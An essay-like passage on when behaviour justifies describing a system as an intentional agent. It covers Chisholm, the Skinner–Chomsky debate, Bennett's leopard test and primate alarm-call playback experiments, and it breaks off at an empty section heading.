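# Interpreting a System as an Intentional Agent: When Behaviour Is Evidence of Meaning

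## Behaviour described physically and behaviour described as meaningful

Interpreting a system as an intentional agent means describing its behaviour in terms of what it believes, wants, notices or means. People do this with one another, with dogs and infants, and half-seriously with thermostats. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such a description claims and what could show it to be right, since the same behaviour can also be described purely as physical events.

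A sale at a vending machine can be described physically or as meaningful behaviour. In the physical description, a metal disc of a certain diameter and weight rolls into a slot, a circuit closes, a motor turns a steel coil, and a can falls into a tray. In the other description, a customer pays and the machine sells her a drink. Both are true, but they group events differently. A coin, a banknote and a tap with a phone have almost nothing physical in common, yet each is a payment. A forged disc of the right diameter and weight triggers the sensor exactly as a coin does, but it is not a payment. The second description also allows for mistakes. If a customer puts in a coin and no can comes out, the sale has gone wrong and she has lost her money, even though no law of physics has been broken.

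Most people would add that the machine knows nothing about money, and that the disc counts as payment only because people treat it as payment. A dog that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opening is a harder case. We can say that sound waves reach its ears and its legs move, or that it hears that dinner is coming and wants some. If the dog's behaviour has meaning, it seems to have that meaning for the dog itself.

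A *system* here is anything an observer marks off from its surroundings and treats as one thing that receives inputs and produces outputs. An *input* is an event at the system's boundary that affects it, and an *output* is an event there that it produces. A *physical kind* is a class of inputs or outputs that share properties the events have in themselves, such as a chemical smell or a muscle movement. An *intentional state* is a state that is about something, such as a belief or a desire, and not only an intention in the everyday sense. The *content* of the state is what it is about, so the content of the dog's belief is that dinner is coming. An *interpretation* assigns meaning to a system's inputs, outputs and states so that its behaviour appears to be that of an agent. A *behavioural theory* explains or defines mental and semantic notions by what a system does, or would do, in given circumstances.

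### Aboutness

In 1874 the German philosopher Franz Brentano proposed that aboutness separates the mental from the physical. He held that every mental phenomenon is about an object, and that nothing merely physical is. He used the scholastic phrase "intentional inexistence", which is usually read to mean that the object exists *in* the mental phenomenon, whether or not it exists anywhere else.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the view its name, "Brentano's thesis", in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), and five years later, in *Perceiving*, he restated it as a claim about sentences. For Diogenes to sit in his tub there must be a tub. But Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, and a horse can want food that never comes. Chisholm turned the contrast into three tests, and a simple sentence that passes any one of them is intentional:

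1. The sentence uses a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it does not. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes.
2. The sentence contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes. "He is able to visit India" fails, because its denial implies that he does not visit.
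3. Swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

Brentano's thesis then has two halves. We never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological. To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, we need either such sentences or a special vocabulary that has no other use. (Somebody could say that a man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive" in place of saying that he takes something to be a deer, but the phrase would have no work to do outside psychology.)

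Sentences about machines often pass the tests too, but Chisholm pointed out that we can replace them with physical descriptions without losing anything we meant. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" contains a clause after "knows", but we can instead say which keys someone presses and which number comes out on the slip. The question is then whether anyone can replace sentences about people in the same way.

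He tried it with expectation, which seemed to him the easiest case. Every expectation has some event that would satisfy it and some event that would upset it. This suggests defining a person as expecting an event if he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the event occurred, or disrupted if and only if it did not. Psychologists might define "fulfilled" as reinforcement and "disrupted" as shock or surprise. Applied to the sentence "Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes," the definition implies that meeting her there should fulfil his bodily state.

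The definition faces counterexamples, and each repair uses a word of the sort that the definition was meant to remove. If he meets his aunt but takes her for somebody else, nothing in him is fulfilled. We can add that he must take the woman to be his aunt, but "take" is an intentional word. If he meets her at the railway station while believing that he is in the bus terminal, he may well be surprised to see her, although the expected event has occurred, so we have to add something about where he believes he is. If he pays a brief visit and does not much care about her, he may leave without either satisfaction or shock, so we must add that he is looking for her. Even that is not enough, since he may find some stronger desire to satisfy on the way.

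Chisholm found a similar problem in attempts to define the meaning of words by behaviour. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that the meaning of "Hund" for a German speaker, Karl, is the condition that a thing must satisfy for Karl to say yes to the question "Hund?" If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes, the fox satisfies the condition for "Hund" by this definition. We might appeal instead to what is true more often than not, but if this is the only fox that Karl ever meets, the fox does not satisfy the condition for his word "Fuchs". The natural solution is to refer to what Karl *believes* the animal to be. A theory of signs has a different problem. If a bell is a sign of food because it affects a dog as food would, we have to specify how similar the effects must be. Requiring only some shared effect is too weak, since any two stimuli have one, but requiring all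 the effects of food would mean that the bell is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it.

None of this proves that a translation is impossible. Chisholm examined the most likely candidates and allowed that the method might work for some simple expectancies of animals and infants. His case rested on the fact that nobody had completed the programme. I draw a narrower lesson from the failures than he did.

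How Jones acts on a belief depends on everything else he believes and wants, so no single belief can be matched with one particular behaviour. A theory could still handle many beliefs and desires at once. Behaviour can also be evidence of a belief without defining it, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without holding that measles is a rash.

### Skinner's programme and Chomsky's review

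Behaviourist psychologists had methodological reasons for doing without belief and desire. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, distinguishes them from philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, who analysed what mental sentences mean. The psychologists wanted laws that connect changes in an organism's surroundings (stimuli) with changes in its behaviour (responses), and they judged a law by how well it let them predict and control behaviour. They argued that only the person who has mental events can observe them, and that these events have outside causes, which a science may as well study directly. For instance, a behaviourist could replace "hunger" with a quantity tied to both hours without food and the response to food.

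B. F. Skinner took the programme furthest. In his standard experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar and a food pellet drops. If the rat then presses more often, the pellet is a reinforcer. If pellets come only when a light flashes, the rat comes to press only then, and the light has gained control over the response. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with the same few concepts. He sorted utterances by the relation between their form and the variables that control them (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), so the same word can belong to different categories. The word "water" is a *mand*, roughly a request, when thirst controls it, and a *tact*, roughly a report, when a glass of water in view controls it.

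In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) accepted the study of inputs and outputs, since nobody has any other data without independent evidence from neurophysiology. He objected to Skinner's claim that the speaker contributes very little, and to how Skinner used laboratory terms outside the laboratory. Chomsky argued that if "stimulus" and "response" refer only to events shown to be lawfully related, the theory covers almost no speech, and if the terms are used more loosely, they merely rename the everyday mental vocabulary.

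One of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner attributed the remark to subtle properties of the painting. But the viewer might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and for each of these Skinner could only name another property of the painting as the stimulus. An observer learns which property it was from the remark itself, so the stimulus can't be used to predict the response. In effect the observer has worked out what the speaker was talking about, which is the content of the remark, and has called it a stimulus. Chomsky made the same complaint about "reinforcement". Skinner applied the term to a writer whose readers will live centuries later, and Chomsky argued that in such a case "is reinforced by" can only be a disguised way of saying "wants" or "hopes for".

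Kenneth MacCorquodale replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). Skinner welcomed the reply in a lecture that accompanies the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, and admitted that he had been shirking a responsibility by not replying himself. A behaviourist can answer the painting example by pointing out that the painting is never the only influence on what the speaker says. Skinner's account also includes the audience and the speaker's motives, which an experimenter can vary. "Dutch" becomes likely if the speaker is asked "Which school is it?", and "Tilted" if the question is "Is it straight?" The experimenter can therefore discover the controlling variables before the speaker answers.

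This answers the charge that the stimulus is always identified only after the response. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the description of the stimulus relies on meaning. "Which school is it?" has the same effect when it is whispered, written on a card or put in another language that the viewer knows. These inputs do not form a physical kind, and the experimenter groups them by their meaning. A behaviourist may hope to group them by the speaker's history of reinforcement instead, but would have to specify that history without using meaning to decide which past events belong to it.

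The dispute between Skinner and Chomsky ended less decisively than its reputation suggests. David Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accuses Chomsky of seriously misunderstanding the place of Skinner's work in science. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017) notes that textbooks tend to present Chomsky as the winner, and concedes that Skinner overstated his case. Skinner's categories also became the basis of treatments for language delay in young children, as *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* (2024) recounts. This is good evidence that the categories are useful, but it leaves open whether a therapist can apply them without understanding what the child means.

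### Taylor's empirical question

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor moved the argument from translating sentences to explaining events. One side holds that people and animals act for the sake of goals, and the other that ordinary physical laws, which don't mention goals, account for everything they do. Taylor thought the dispute had lasted partly because nobody had made clear "what the relevant evidence is which would decide it" (quoted in Ayers).

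Behaviourists thought that no evidence could favour purpose because they took a purpose to be an extra cause, hidden inside the organism and acting on the body alongside the causes we can see. Science can do nothing with a cause that nobody can observe. Taylor rejected this view and argued that to explain an action by its goal is to claim that it occurred because the situation required it for that goal. This claim is causal and can be tested without assuming a hidden cause. For an agent, the situation has to be the situation as the agent sees it, which brings content into the explanation. Taylor also denied that the mental is unobservable, since we often observe another person's state of mind by observing the person.

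Taylor therefore treats the choice between purposive and mechanistic explanation as an empirical matter that neither side can settle by definition. He wrote in his *Conclusion* that the phenomena "seem to point" towards purpose in humans and animals alike, and he hoped to strengthen the case by showing that theories built on the opposite assumption were inadequate. But the failure of the behaviourist theories of the 1950s does not show that every mechanistic theory will fail. Jon Ringen's *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976) also disputes that all behaviourism was mechanistic. Skinner himself called operant behaviour, such as the rat's bar-pressing, "the field of purpose", and Ringen finds limited support for him in Taylor's own analysis, since the experimenter counts a bar press whichever movements the rat uses to make it.

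Chomsky describes an experiment in which the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without any reward. When he later put food in it, they made markedly fewer errors than rats that had not explored it, which suggests they had learned the layout before they had anything to gain by it. Defenders of the view that learning requires the reduction of some drive answered that exploring had satisfied an exploratory drive. Chomsky objected that if the learning is the only sign of the drive, their claim can no longer be false. The same objection could be made against anyone who credits the rat with a new belief or desire after each surprising run. A single run through the maze cannot decide between the two accounts of the rat because it fits both, just as one disc and one can fit both accounts of the vending machine.

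## Why relations carry the evidence

Watching the rat run the same maze a hundred more times would not help much, because those runs would also fit both accounts. An observer has to change something between runs. What to change depends on what an intentional description adds to a physical one, namely relations between the rat's inputs, its outputs and the rest of the world.

### Three relations

A dog may hear a tin opening or its bowl scraping on the floor, smell meat, or see its owner walk to the cupboard. These inputs share no pitch, colour or chemical, but each is evidence that dinner is coming. An input's relation to what it is evidence of is called *evidential*. Running to the kitchen, scratching at the door and whining use different muscles, but any of them may get the dog fed, and the relation of such an output to what it brings about is called *instrumental*.

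In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sorts inputs and outputs into two kinds each. Inputs form an evidential kind if they are all evidence of the same thing, and a sensory kind if they resemble one another in themselves, as whiffs of one chemical do. Outputs form an instrumental kind if they tend to have the same result, and a motor kind if the same muscles move in the same way. Sensory and motor kinds are physical kinds, though a sensory kind also depends on what the animal can detect. For example, the situations in which a dog bristles may seem to us to share only the presence of another, frightened animal, but the dog smells the same substance every time.

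The third relation pairs the animal's inputs with its outputs. The smell of a leopard is evidence of a leopard even if no monkey is there to smell it, and digging in the right spot would uncover a bone whether or not any dog digs. We can't learn anything about an animal from facts like these until we know which inputs lead it to which outputs. We can describe that pairing physically, by saying that certain muscles contract after a certain smell. We can also describe it using the other two relations, by saying that when the animal has evidence that some action would get it food, it performs that action. The dispute between mechanistic and intentional accounts of an animal is over which description captures the pairing.

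### Goals, registration and belief

Bennett worked out his theory in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) and sketched it again in *Cognitive ethology* (1983). The sketch was a comment on a paper in which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett encouraged students of animal behaviour to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. Bennett favoured this but thought they first needed a theory of what behaviour must be like to justify such explanations.

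He started with an idea from Taylor. An animal has the *instrumental property* A/G if its position and build ensure that, if it soon does A, it will be G shortly afterwards. A cat below a nest full of chicks has the property climb/eat, but a dog in the same place lacks it because dogs can't climb. The definition involves nothing mental, and nobody could discover the property by examining the cat without its surroundings.

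We can then say what it would be for an animal to have G as a goal:

> For any action *a* that the animal is physically able to do, whenever it is *a*/G, it does *a*.

An animal whose goal is to eat climbs when climbing would lead to eating, kills when killing would, and so on. The generalisation covers all these movements because *a* can stand for any of them.

Unfortunately, it is false of every actual animal. Bennett could decide to feed a dog if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. The dog would then have the relevant instrumental property, but it would stay hungry because nothing has informed it of the arrangement. The generalisation therefore needs an amendment:

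> For any action *a* that the animal is physically able to do, whenever it *registers* that it is *a*/G, it does *a*.

Bennett uses "registers" to mean that the animal has the information, leaving open whether it is conscious of anything. Belief is one kind of registration. He thought it differed from simpler kinds in degree, and in 1976 he drew the line partly by *educability*, the capacity to change one's ways in the light of experience. By 1983 he thought he had probably drawn it in the wrong place, but he considered this much less important than the structure that belief shares with simpler kinds of registration.

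An animal can also be wrong about what will bring it food. To allow for this, Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, compares the animal's situation with a *comparison set* of situations that resemble it, given the animal's senses, and in which some action can get the animal food. A bird that pecks at a painted berry gets nothing, but the same movement would probably have brought it food in a situation from the comparison set. We can therefore treat the peck as a mistaken attempt to eat.

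It may still be unclear what the error is. Suppose an animal catches flies but sometimes snaps up a piece of windblown bark. It may wrongly think the bark is a fly, or correctly think it is getting something small and dark. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would look at how the animal behaves toward flies and bark in other situations. If it also gets flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, this is evidence that it wants flies and snapped at the bark by mistake.

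Some philosophers would resist the move from facts to registered facts. Rowland Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, argues that a fact can explain an action directly: for example, Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it. Most philosophers would say the real explanation is that he *thought* he could not afford it. Stout replies that we can credit Boris with thoughts only because we can already explain what he does by the facts, with some allowance for error. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, holds that no fact about the surroundings explains behaviour unless it somehow registers on the animal. But Bennett's evidence for what registers is also how behaviour fits the surroundings, so he and Stout disagree less about evidence than about which explanation is more basic.

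### The leopard test

Suppose a monkey seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Bennett's simplified generalisation is that whenever the monkey registers that it is in danger from a leopard, it does something that tends to get it out of danger.

A *lower-level rival* explains the same behaviour with fewer intentional notions, or none. Here, the rival would be a link between a stimulus S and a response R. S might be a smell that a chemist can define without mentioning what it is evidence of. R might be a movement that a physiologist can define by the muscles it uses, without mentioning what it achieves. If the monkey does R whenever it smells S, and this covers every case we had counted as avoiding leopards, Bennett would drop the leopard description. He would do so whether the monkey was born with the link or learned it.

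In the forest, the smell usually comes from a leopard, and the movement usually gets the monkey away from it. Ordinary observation may therefore fit both explanations, so we have to find or create situations in which they predict different behaviour.

| Situation | If the monkey links S to R | If the monkey avoids leopards |
|---|---|---|
| Smell S, a leopard nearby, and R is a way out | R | R |
| No smell S, but another sign of a leopard, such as a spotted tail | No prediction | Escape |
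| Smell S and a leopard, but R leads to a dead end | R | A different escape |
| Smell S, after the monkey has had a chance to learn that it no longer means a leopard here | R | No escape |

Bennett's test asks for new signs of leopards and situations that require a new means of escape. The last row reverses the test by keeping the smell and removing the leopard.

He gives the monkey some trials to learn from, since it can't be expected to know what an unfamiliar sign means. But an animal trained on the spotted tail may simply have acquired a second link. Combining signs and escapes helps with this problem. Suppose there are five signs of leopards and four settings, each with its own best escape. An animal that learns link by link has to learn all twenty combinations. An animal that registers the danger can learn five signs and four escapes, nine things in all, and then cope with combinations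 it has never met. If the monkey learns about the tail in a clearing and then responds to it correctly in a thicket, that supports the leopard description, because the links it was trained on don't cover that case.

Dennett had worried that good evidence for beliefs comes from unusual episodes, while scientists distrust anecdotes and want behaviour that an animal repeats. Bennett denied that there was a conflict. He argued that repeated behaviour is good evidence if it consistently links signs of leopards to escapes from them, but poor evidence if it only links a smell to a movement. He also thought that an observer could in principle collect the right cases without interfering, though he later conjectured that definitive answers would always require experiments, such as playback studies, in which researchers broadcast recorded calls to wild animals.

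### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the leopard test applies to any system:

1. An intentional description sorts inputs by what they are evidence of and outputs by what they bring about.
2. This sorting can cut across physical kinds. Inputs with nothing physical in common can be evidence of the same thing, and inputs that are physically alike can be evidence of different things. The same is true of outputs and their results.
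3. In cases where the two ways of sorting coincide, the intentional generalisation and its physical rival fit equally well, so these cases cannot favour either.
4. A generalisation gains support against a rival from cases that it gets right and the rival gets wrong or does not cover.
5. The telling cases are therefore those in which the physical kind changes while the relation stays the same, or the relation changes while the physical kind stays the same.

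Step 4 is an ordinary principle about evidence, and quantifying it requires comparing the probabilities of the rival descriptions. Step 2 describes something that is possible but may not be true of a given animal. If a monkey's only response to leopards is to make one movement when it detects one smell, no case favours the intentional description.

Physical facts are still relevant to the argument. A leopard can affect a monkey only through light, sound, chemicals and touch, and an experimenter who doesn't know what the monkey can smell cannot rule out that the supposedly different signs all share one scent. But a chemical analysis of S, however careful, will not show that S means a leopard to the monkey.

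Variety in the inputs that prompt a behaviour matters more than variety in the behaviour itself. Bennett's early examples had both, and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett came to accept part of this. A monkey may give the same alarm call every time, but if many different sights, sounds and smells prompt it, and all they share is that they are signs of a predator, the calls are good evidence that the monkey thinks a predator is near. The opposite case would be an animal that receives exactly the same smell each time and then runs, climbs or digs, whichever will get it food. Bennett calls this magic, because the animal could not adjust its movements unless something it senses differed from one occasion to the next.

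### Rivals that also mention beliefs and desires

A lower-level rival explanation can still be intentional. When one monkey, Tom, calls and another, Sam, runs up a tree, Tom may want Sam to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or he may only want Sam to be in a tree. The second explanation is lower-level because it attributes to Tom a desire about Sam's movements but no thought about Sam's mind.

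Bennett applies the same test again. If a leopard always makes trees the right place to be, we can't use Tom's calls to decide between the two explanations. It doesn't help if Tom also calls when Sam is already in a tree, since he may want Sam to stay there. Tom would have to call in situations where the right response to a leopard varies widely, so that Sam should freeze, climb or hide depending on where he is and what he is doing. If these responses have nothing in common except that they suit the presence of a leopard, we need "there is a leopard nearby" to describe what Tom wants from Sam.

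In 1991 Bennett found another rival explanation that covers these cases. Tom may have learned simply that when he calls, his companions don't get eaten. This physical outcome is common to all the cases, so we can group them without referring to anybody's beliefs. Bennett therefore replaced the leopard with an imaginary object, a "Quark", which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. Information about a Quark has many uses, and they share no single benefit. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he doubts that we will ever be entitled to say that a non-human animal tried to make another believe something, but he doesn't regard this as a fault in the standard.

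### A list of links always fits

It seems easy to explain the monkey's behaviour in the leopard test without intentional notions. If the monkey responds to the smell, the spotted tail, a growl and the cries of other monkeys, an opponent of intentional interpretation can list these four physical stimuli with the movements that follow each, and the list will fit every observation.

Bennett considers an animal whose cry turns out to have dozens of different triggers. We would look for something they share. We might find nothing, or we might find a faint smell or high-pitched sound that was present every time, in which case a simple link was the right explanation. The triggers might also share only that each is evidence of a predator. A list of triggers would then still be accurate, but it would give us no reason to expect a cry at a new sign of a predator. We would have to wait for the cry and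 then add an entry, much as Skinner had to wait for the response "Dutch" before he could name the stimulus.

The evidential generalisation could have the same defect. Bennett describes a man, Joe, who hates every city he knows that has a ward system of government, and no others. He hates each of these forty or so cities for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives us no reason to think he will hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might by chance contain forty mechanisms that all get it food. Bennett admits that he completely overlooked this problem in 1976.

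He sees two ways to fill the gap. If the animal's ancestors survived because they had food-getting mechanisms, then finding some of these mechanisms is a reason to expect others. If the animal can learn which actions bring food, we can expect it to use clues and methods we have not yet seen it use. Either is enough. But a common cause is not, since one freak mutation might in theory produce all forty mechanisms, and seeing some at work would still be no evidence of the rest.

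An opponent could go further and offer a list that covers every possible input in advance. Bennett accepts that such a list exists if physical causes determine everything the animal does. Descartes had argued that no machine could act as we do in all the circumstances of life, because reason is a "universal instrument" while a physical organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. Bennett answers that a universal instrument must be a large collection of particular ones. The complete list would describe how the animal manages to seek food in so many ways, so it is compatible with the claim that the animal seeks food.

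The two descriptions are still useful for different predictions. Bennett imagines a predator approaching an animal whose brain a physiologist understands almost perfectly. She can predict that the animal will move towards a tree and make climbing movements, but because her knowledge is slightly inaccurate, she can't predict whether it will grip the trunk firmly enough to escape. Someone who knows only what the animal wants and registers may be unable to say whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something that improves its chances of escape.

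### Whether purposive laws are empty

Another objection is that we infer what a goal required from what the animal did, and a law that we apply this way cannot fail. Whether the dog barks or lies down, we would say that its goal required it to do so.

The instrumental property answers this objection for the simple form of the law. An experimenter who has decided to feed the dog only if it lies down and stands up three times knows what will get the dog food before it does anything. When the dog fails to do this, the simple law is false, which an empty law could not be. The objection is more serious for the amended law. Whenever the animal fails to act, we can say that it did not register its opportunity or that it wanted something else. We can explain anything it does just as easily. Bennett notes that if an animal climbs a tree, we could suppose that it wants to get warm and thinks there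 is a fire up there, or that it is hungry and thinks the treetop is edible.

To prevent this, he requires that what an animal registers depend in a regular way on its surroundings and its senses. He also requires that its desires stay the same or change slowly, unless we can observe something that would change them, such as a large meal. We can then state what the animal registers and wants before it acts, and our prediction can turn out wrong. This also answers the worry about crediting the rat with a new belief or desire after each surprising run, as long as we keep the same hypothesis for the next run.

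The physiologist Denis Noble objected to Taylor on different grounds in *Charles Taylor on Teleological Explanation* (1967). As he recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022), Taylor seemed to need differences in behaviour or purpose that have no counterpart in the nervous system, which a physiologist could hardly accept. Taylor replied that each behavioural state B1, B2, B3 could have its own neural state E1, E2, E3. The series of B states might still show a pattern that explains the behaviour, while the E states, taken in the same order, show none. Noble answered that the validity of purposive explanation would then be a conceptual issue, not an empirical one. He now regards organisms as purposeful agents but still thinks this point is valid.

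I think Noble was half right. In his reply, Taylor gives up any hope of finding movements that physical causes leave unexplained and so showing that purposive explanation is needed. But whether a particular animal's behaviour shows a purposive pattern that its neural states lack is an empirical question, and the leopard test is one way to investigate it. Whether such a pattern counts as an explanation remains a conceptual question. The debate continued in 1968, when D. H. Mellor charged Taylor with two fallacies, and in 1970, when L. G. Holborow replied with an article on Mellor's own mistakes. Larry Wright revised Taylor's analysis in 1972 and argued that purposive explanations require nothing that an empiricist would find unorthodox.

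### Why mechanism should win a tie

When one purposive and one mechanistic generalisation cover the same cases, Bennett prefers the mechanistic one because mechanistic concepts are more basic and apply more widely. He would perhaps prefer the mechanistic explanation even if it took two or three generalisations to cover those cases. He later turned this rule into a *unity condition*, on which a system has genuine goals and thoughts only if some class of its inputs and outputs falls under a single intentional account and under no single mechanistic one.

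A thermostat fails this condition because we can explain what it does without saying that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. A vending machine does not even resemble a goal-seeker, since it does nothing in order to get coins. A chameleon catching a fly looks more promising, but Bennett expects thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if one simple mechanism turned out to aim the tongue and release it.

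Peacocke did not share this reaction, and it is weak evidence because people's reactions to such cases differ. Bennett has a better argument. Chemical explanations go deeper, apply more widely and can be more precise, so anyone who explains behaviour by thoughts and wants should be able to say why. Bennett's answer is that intentional explanations group episodes in a way that chemistry does not. Hardly anybody believes the alternative answer that chemistry leaves some movements unexplained. If we instead pleaded ignorance of the chemistry, we would have to give up talk of beliefs once we knew enough. If we said that no justification was necessary, nothing would prevent us from crediting a lectern with beliefs. The monkey with one smell and one movement gives us no grouping that chemistry lacks, so Bennett's justification is missing.

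In 1991 Bennett became more cautious about the general rule of preferring lower explanations. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right. The rule is then only advice about what to expect, and it is good advice on Earth because most minds here happen to be simple. If two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, the higher one has to include something extra to explain why the animal never uses its additional capacity. For example, we could say that an animal lacks the concept of four, or that it has the concept but a mental block stops it from using it except to compare groups of four with other groups. The second account adds both a concept and a block, and unless we can justify these additions, we should prefer the first. This is the ordinary preference for simplicity and requires no special suspicion of minds.

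This is a sound reason for leaving goals out of our account of the thermostat, but a weaker reason for Bennett's further claim that the intentional account is false, since a description can be unnecessary and still true. The rule also depends on how we count mechanisms. Bennett counts the chameleon's tongue as one mechanism, even though its direction varies with the position of the fly, because a few adjustable quantities control the variation. He holds that one mechanism is too few for genuine goals and thousands are enough, but he sets no number at which goals become genuine, and he calls intentional description "permissible but not very good" for many of the cases in between.

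## Experiments that separate meaning from physical form

Using a hidden loudspeaker, a researcher can play a monkey a chosen sign of a leopard when no leopard is there. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler used this method with wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. Later experiments on monkeys and apes addressed rival explanations that theirs had left open. Researchers have also studied the interpreter, asking what makes a human infant treat a moving shape as an agent.

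### Vervet alarm calls

Vervets give acoustically different alarm calls to leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Monkeys that hear a leopard alarm tend to run into trees, where a leopard cannot easily ambush them. They look up or run into bushes at an eagle alarm, and look down at a snake alarm. But in ordinary life the listeners may have seen the predator themselves or be copying other monkeys that saw it.

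To rule this out, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recorded alarms 88 times with no predator present and filmed the listeners for ten seconds before and after each call (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). For monkeys on the ground, the table shows the number of trials in which at least one monkey showed more of a given behaviour after the call than before it.

| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
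|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The snake alarms had the clearest effect. In most of the leopard trials no monkey ran into a tree, and the difference between leopard and eagle alarms in this respect fell just short of statistical significance.

Seyfarth and colleagues tested whether an alarm call expresses only how aroused the caller is, as some researchers then thought. If it does, listeners should react to features that reflect arousal, such as length and loudness. Seyfarth's team played a short version of each call, lasting about 0.3 seconds, and a long one of nearly four seconds. In a second set of trials, they made the three types about equally loud. The monkeys still responded differently to the three types, which is good evidence against the arousal explanation.

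Another possible explanation is that each sound simply triggers its own movement. The simplest version, with one movement per call, fits poorly because responses depended on where the monkeys were. Eagle alarms sent monkeys on the ground into cover, but in 5 of 17 trials they made monkeys in trees run *out* of the tree, which no leopard or snake alarm did. However, each call could still trigger two movements, one on the ground and one in the trees. That takes only six rules, and a monkey could have inherited or learned each one separately. The experiment can't rule this out because each danger had only one sound. It shows that a call can cause the response without a predator, but not whether the monkeys group calls by sound or by meaning.

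It is also unclear how specific each alarm's meaning is. Adults gave 64% of their 122 well-documented alarms to four species: leopards, martial eagles, pythons and baboons. Infants called at many more things, including warthogs, pigeons and falling leaves, but they gave eagle alarms mainly to birds, leopard alarms to land mammals, and snake alarms to snakes or long thin objects. As with the fly and the windblown bark, there are two possible interpretations when an infant gives an eagle alarm to a pigeon. It may have mistaken the pigeon for an eagle or correctly classed it as a bird.

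The philosopher Colin Allen argues in *Intentionality* (2001) that once we know which things a dog can tell apart, we can describe its belief about a squirrel in human words and cancel the associations that don't apply. He disagrees with philosophers who conclude that we can't state what an animal's beliefs are about because our words draw distinctions that the animal doesn't. He also thinks we don't need to define intentionality first. Chemists investigated gold by its colour and density long before they understood atomic structure, and what they learned changed their concept of gold.

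### Two sounds with one meaning

People judge "treachery" to be similar to "deceit", which sounds different, but not to "lechery", which sounds alike. In a 1988 experiment, Cheney and Seyfarth tested whether vervets also compare calls by meaning. They describe the experiment in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996).

Female vervets often give a long trill, or "wrr", when they meet a neighbouring group. If the encounter turns aggressive, they often give a different call, a "chutter". Researchers repeatedly played one female's wrr to another vervet when no other group was near, until the listener stopped responding. The listener then largely ignored the same female's chutter too. But a listener that had stopped responding to a female's leopard alarm reacted strongly to her eagle alarm. Loss of interest therefore carried over between the calls with similar meanings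 but not between those with different meanings.

The caller's identity also matters. According to The Open University's *Vocal communication*, listeners that had learned to ignore one monkey's chutter responded at once to a chutter from another monkey. They seem to have stopped trusting the first monkey on the subject of rival groups, but they had not lost interest in the groups themselves.

This result is difficult to explain by sound alone, unless wrrs and chutters sound more alike to a vervet than leopard and eagle alarms do. But a listener may have linked wrrs and chutters directly to each other, without any thought of a rival group. The two calls occur in the same encounters, so it will often have heard them close together.

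Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, used the sounds of predators as well as the calls of monkeys. They played two sounds to wild Diana monkeys, five minutes apart. If the monkeys responded less to the second sound, the researchers could ask which feature of the first had prepared them for it. These are the trials that ended with a leopard's growls:

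| First sound | Similar sound to the growls? | Same predator? | Response to the growls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard growls | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| A male monkey's leopard alarm | No | Yes | Weak |
| A male monkey's eagle alarm | No | No | Strong |

The middle row is the important one because monkeys that compared only the sounds should have found the growls new after a male's alarm call. The monkeys tested instead responded as though they already knew about the leopard.

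A link between sound and response could still produce this pattern. Growls and leopard alarms may both prompt the same calls from a listener, and a monkey that has just given those calls may be slow to give them again. The response itself would then have worn off, and the monkey would need no information about a leopard.

Association is also often offered as a lower-level rival explanation, but it competes with the claim that a monkey takes a call to mean a leopard only if the monkey connects the sound directly to a movement. If the monkey has learned by association that growls and alarm calls both go with leopards, association explains how it came to have that information. Seyfarth and Cheney, in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, compare what listeners learn in the wild to conditioning in the laboratory, and they also hold that listeners use calls to represent their surroundings.

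### One sound with two meanings

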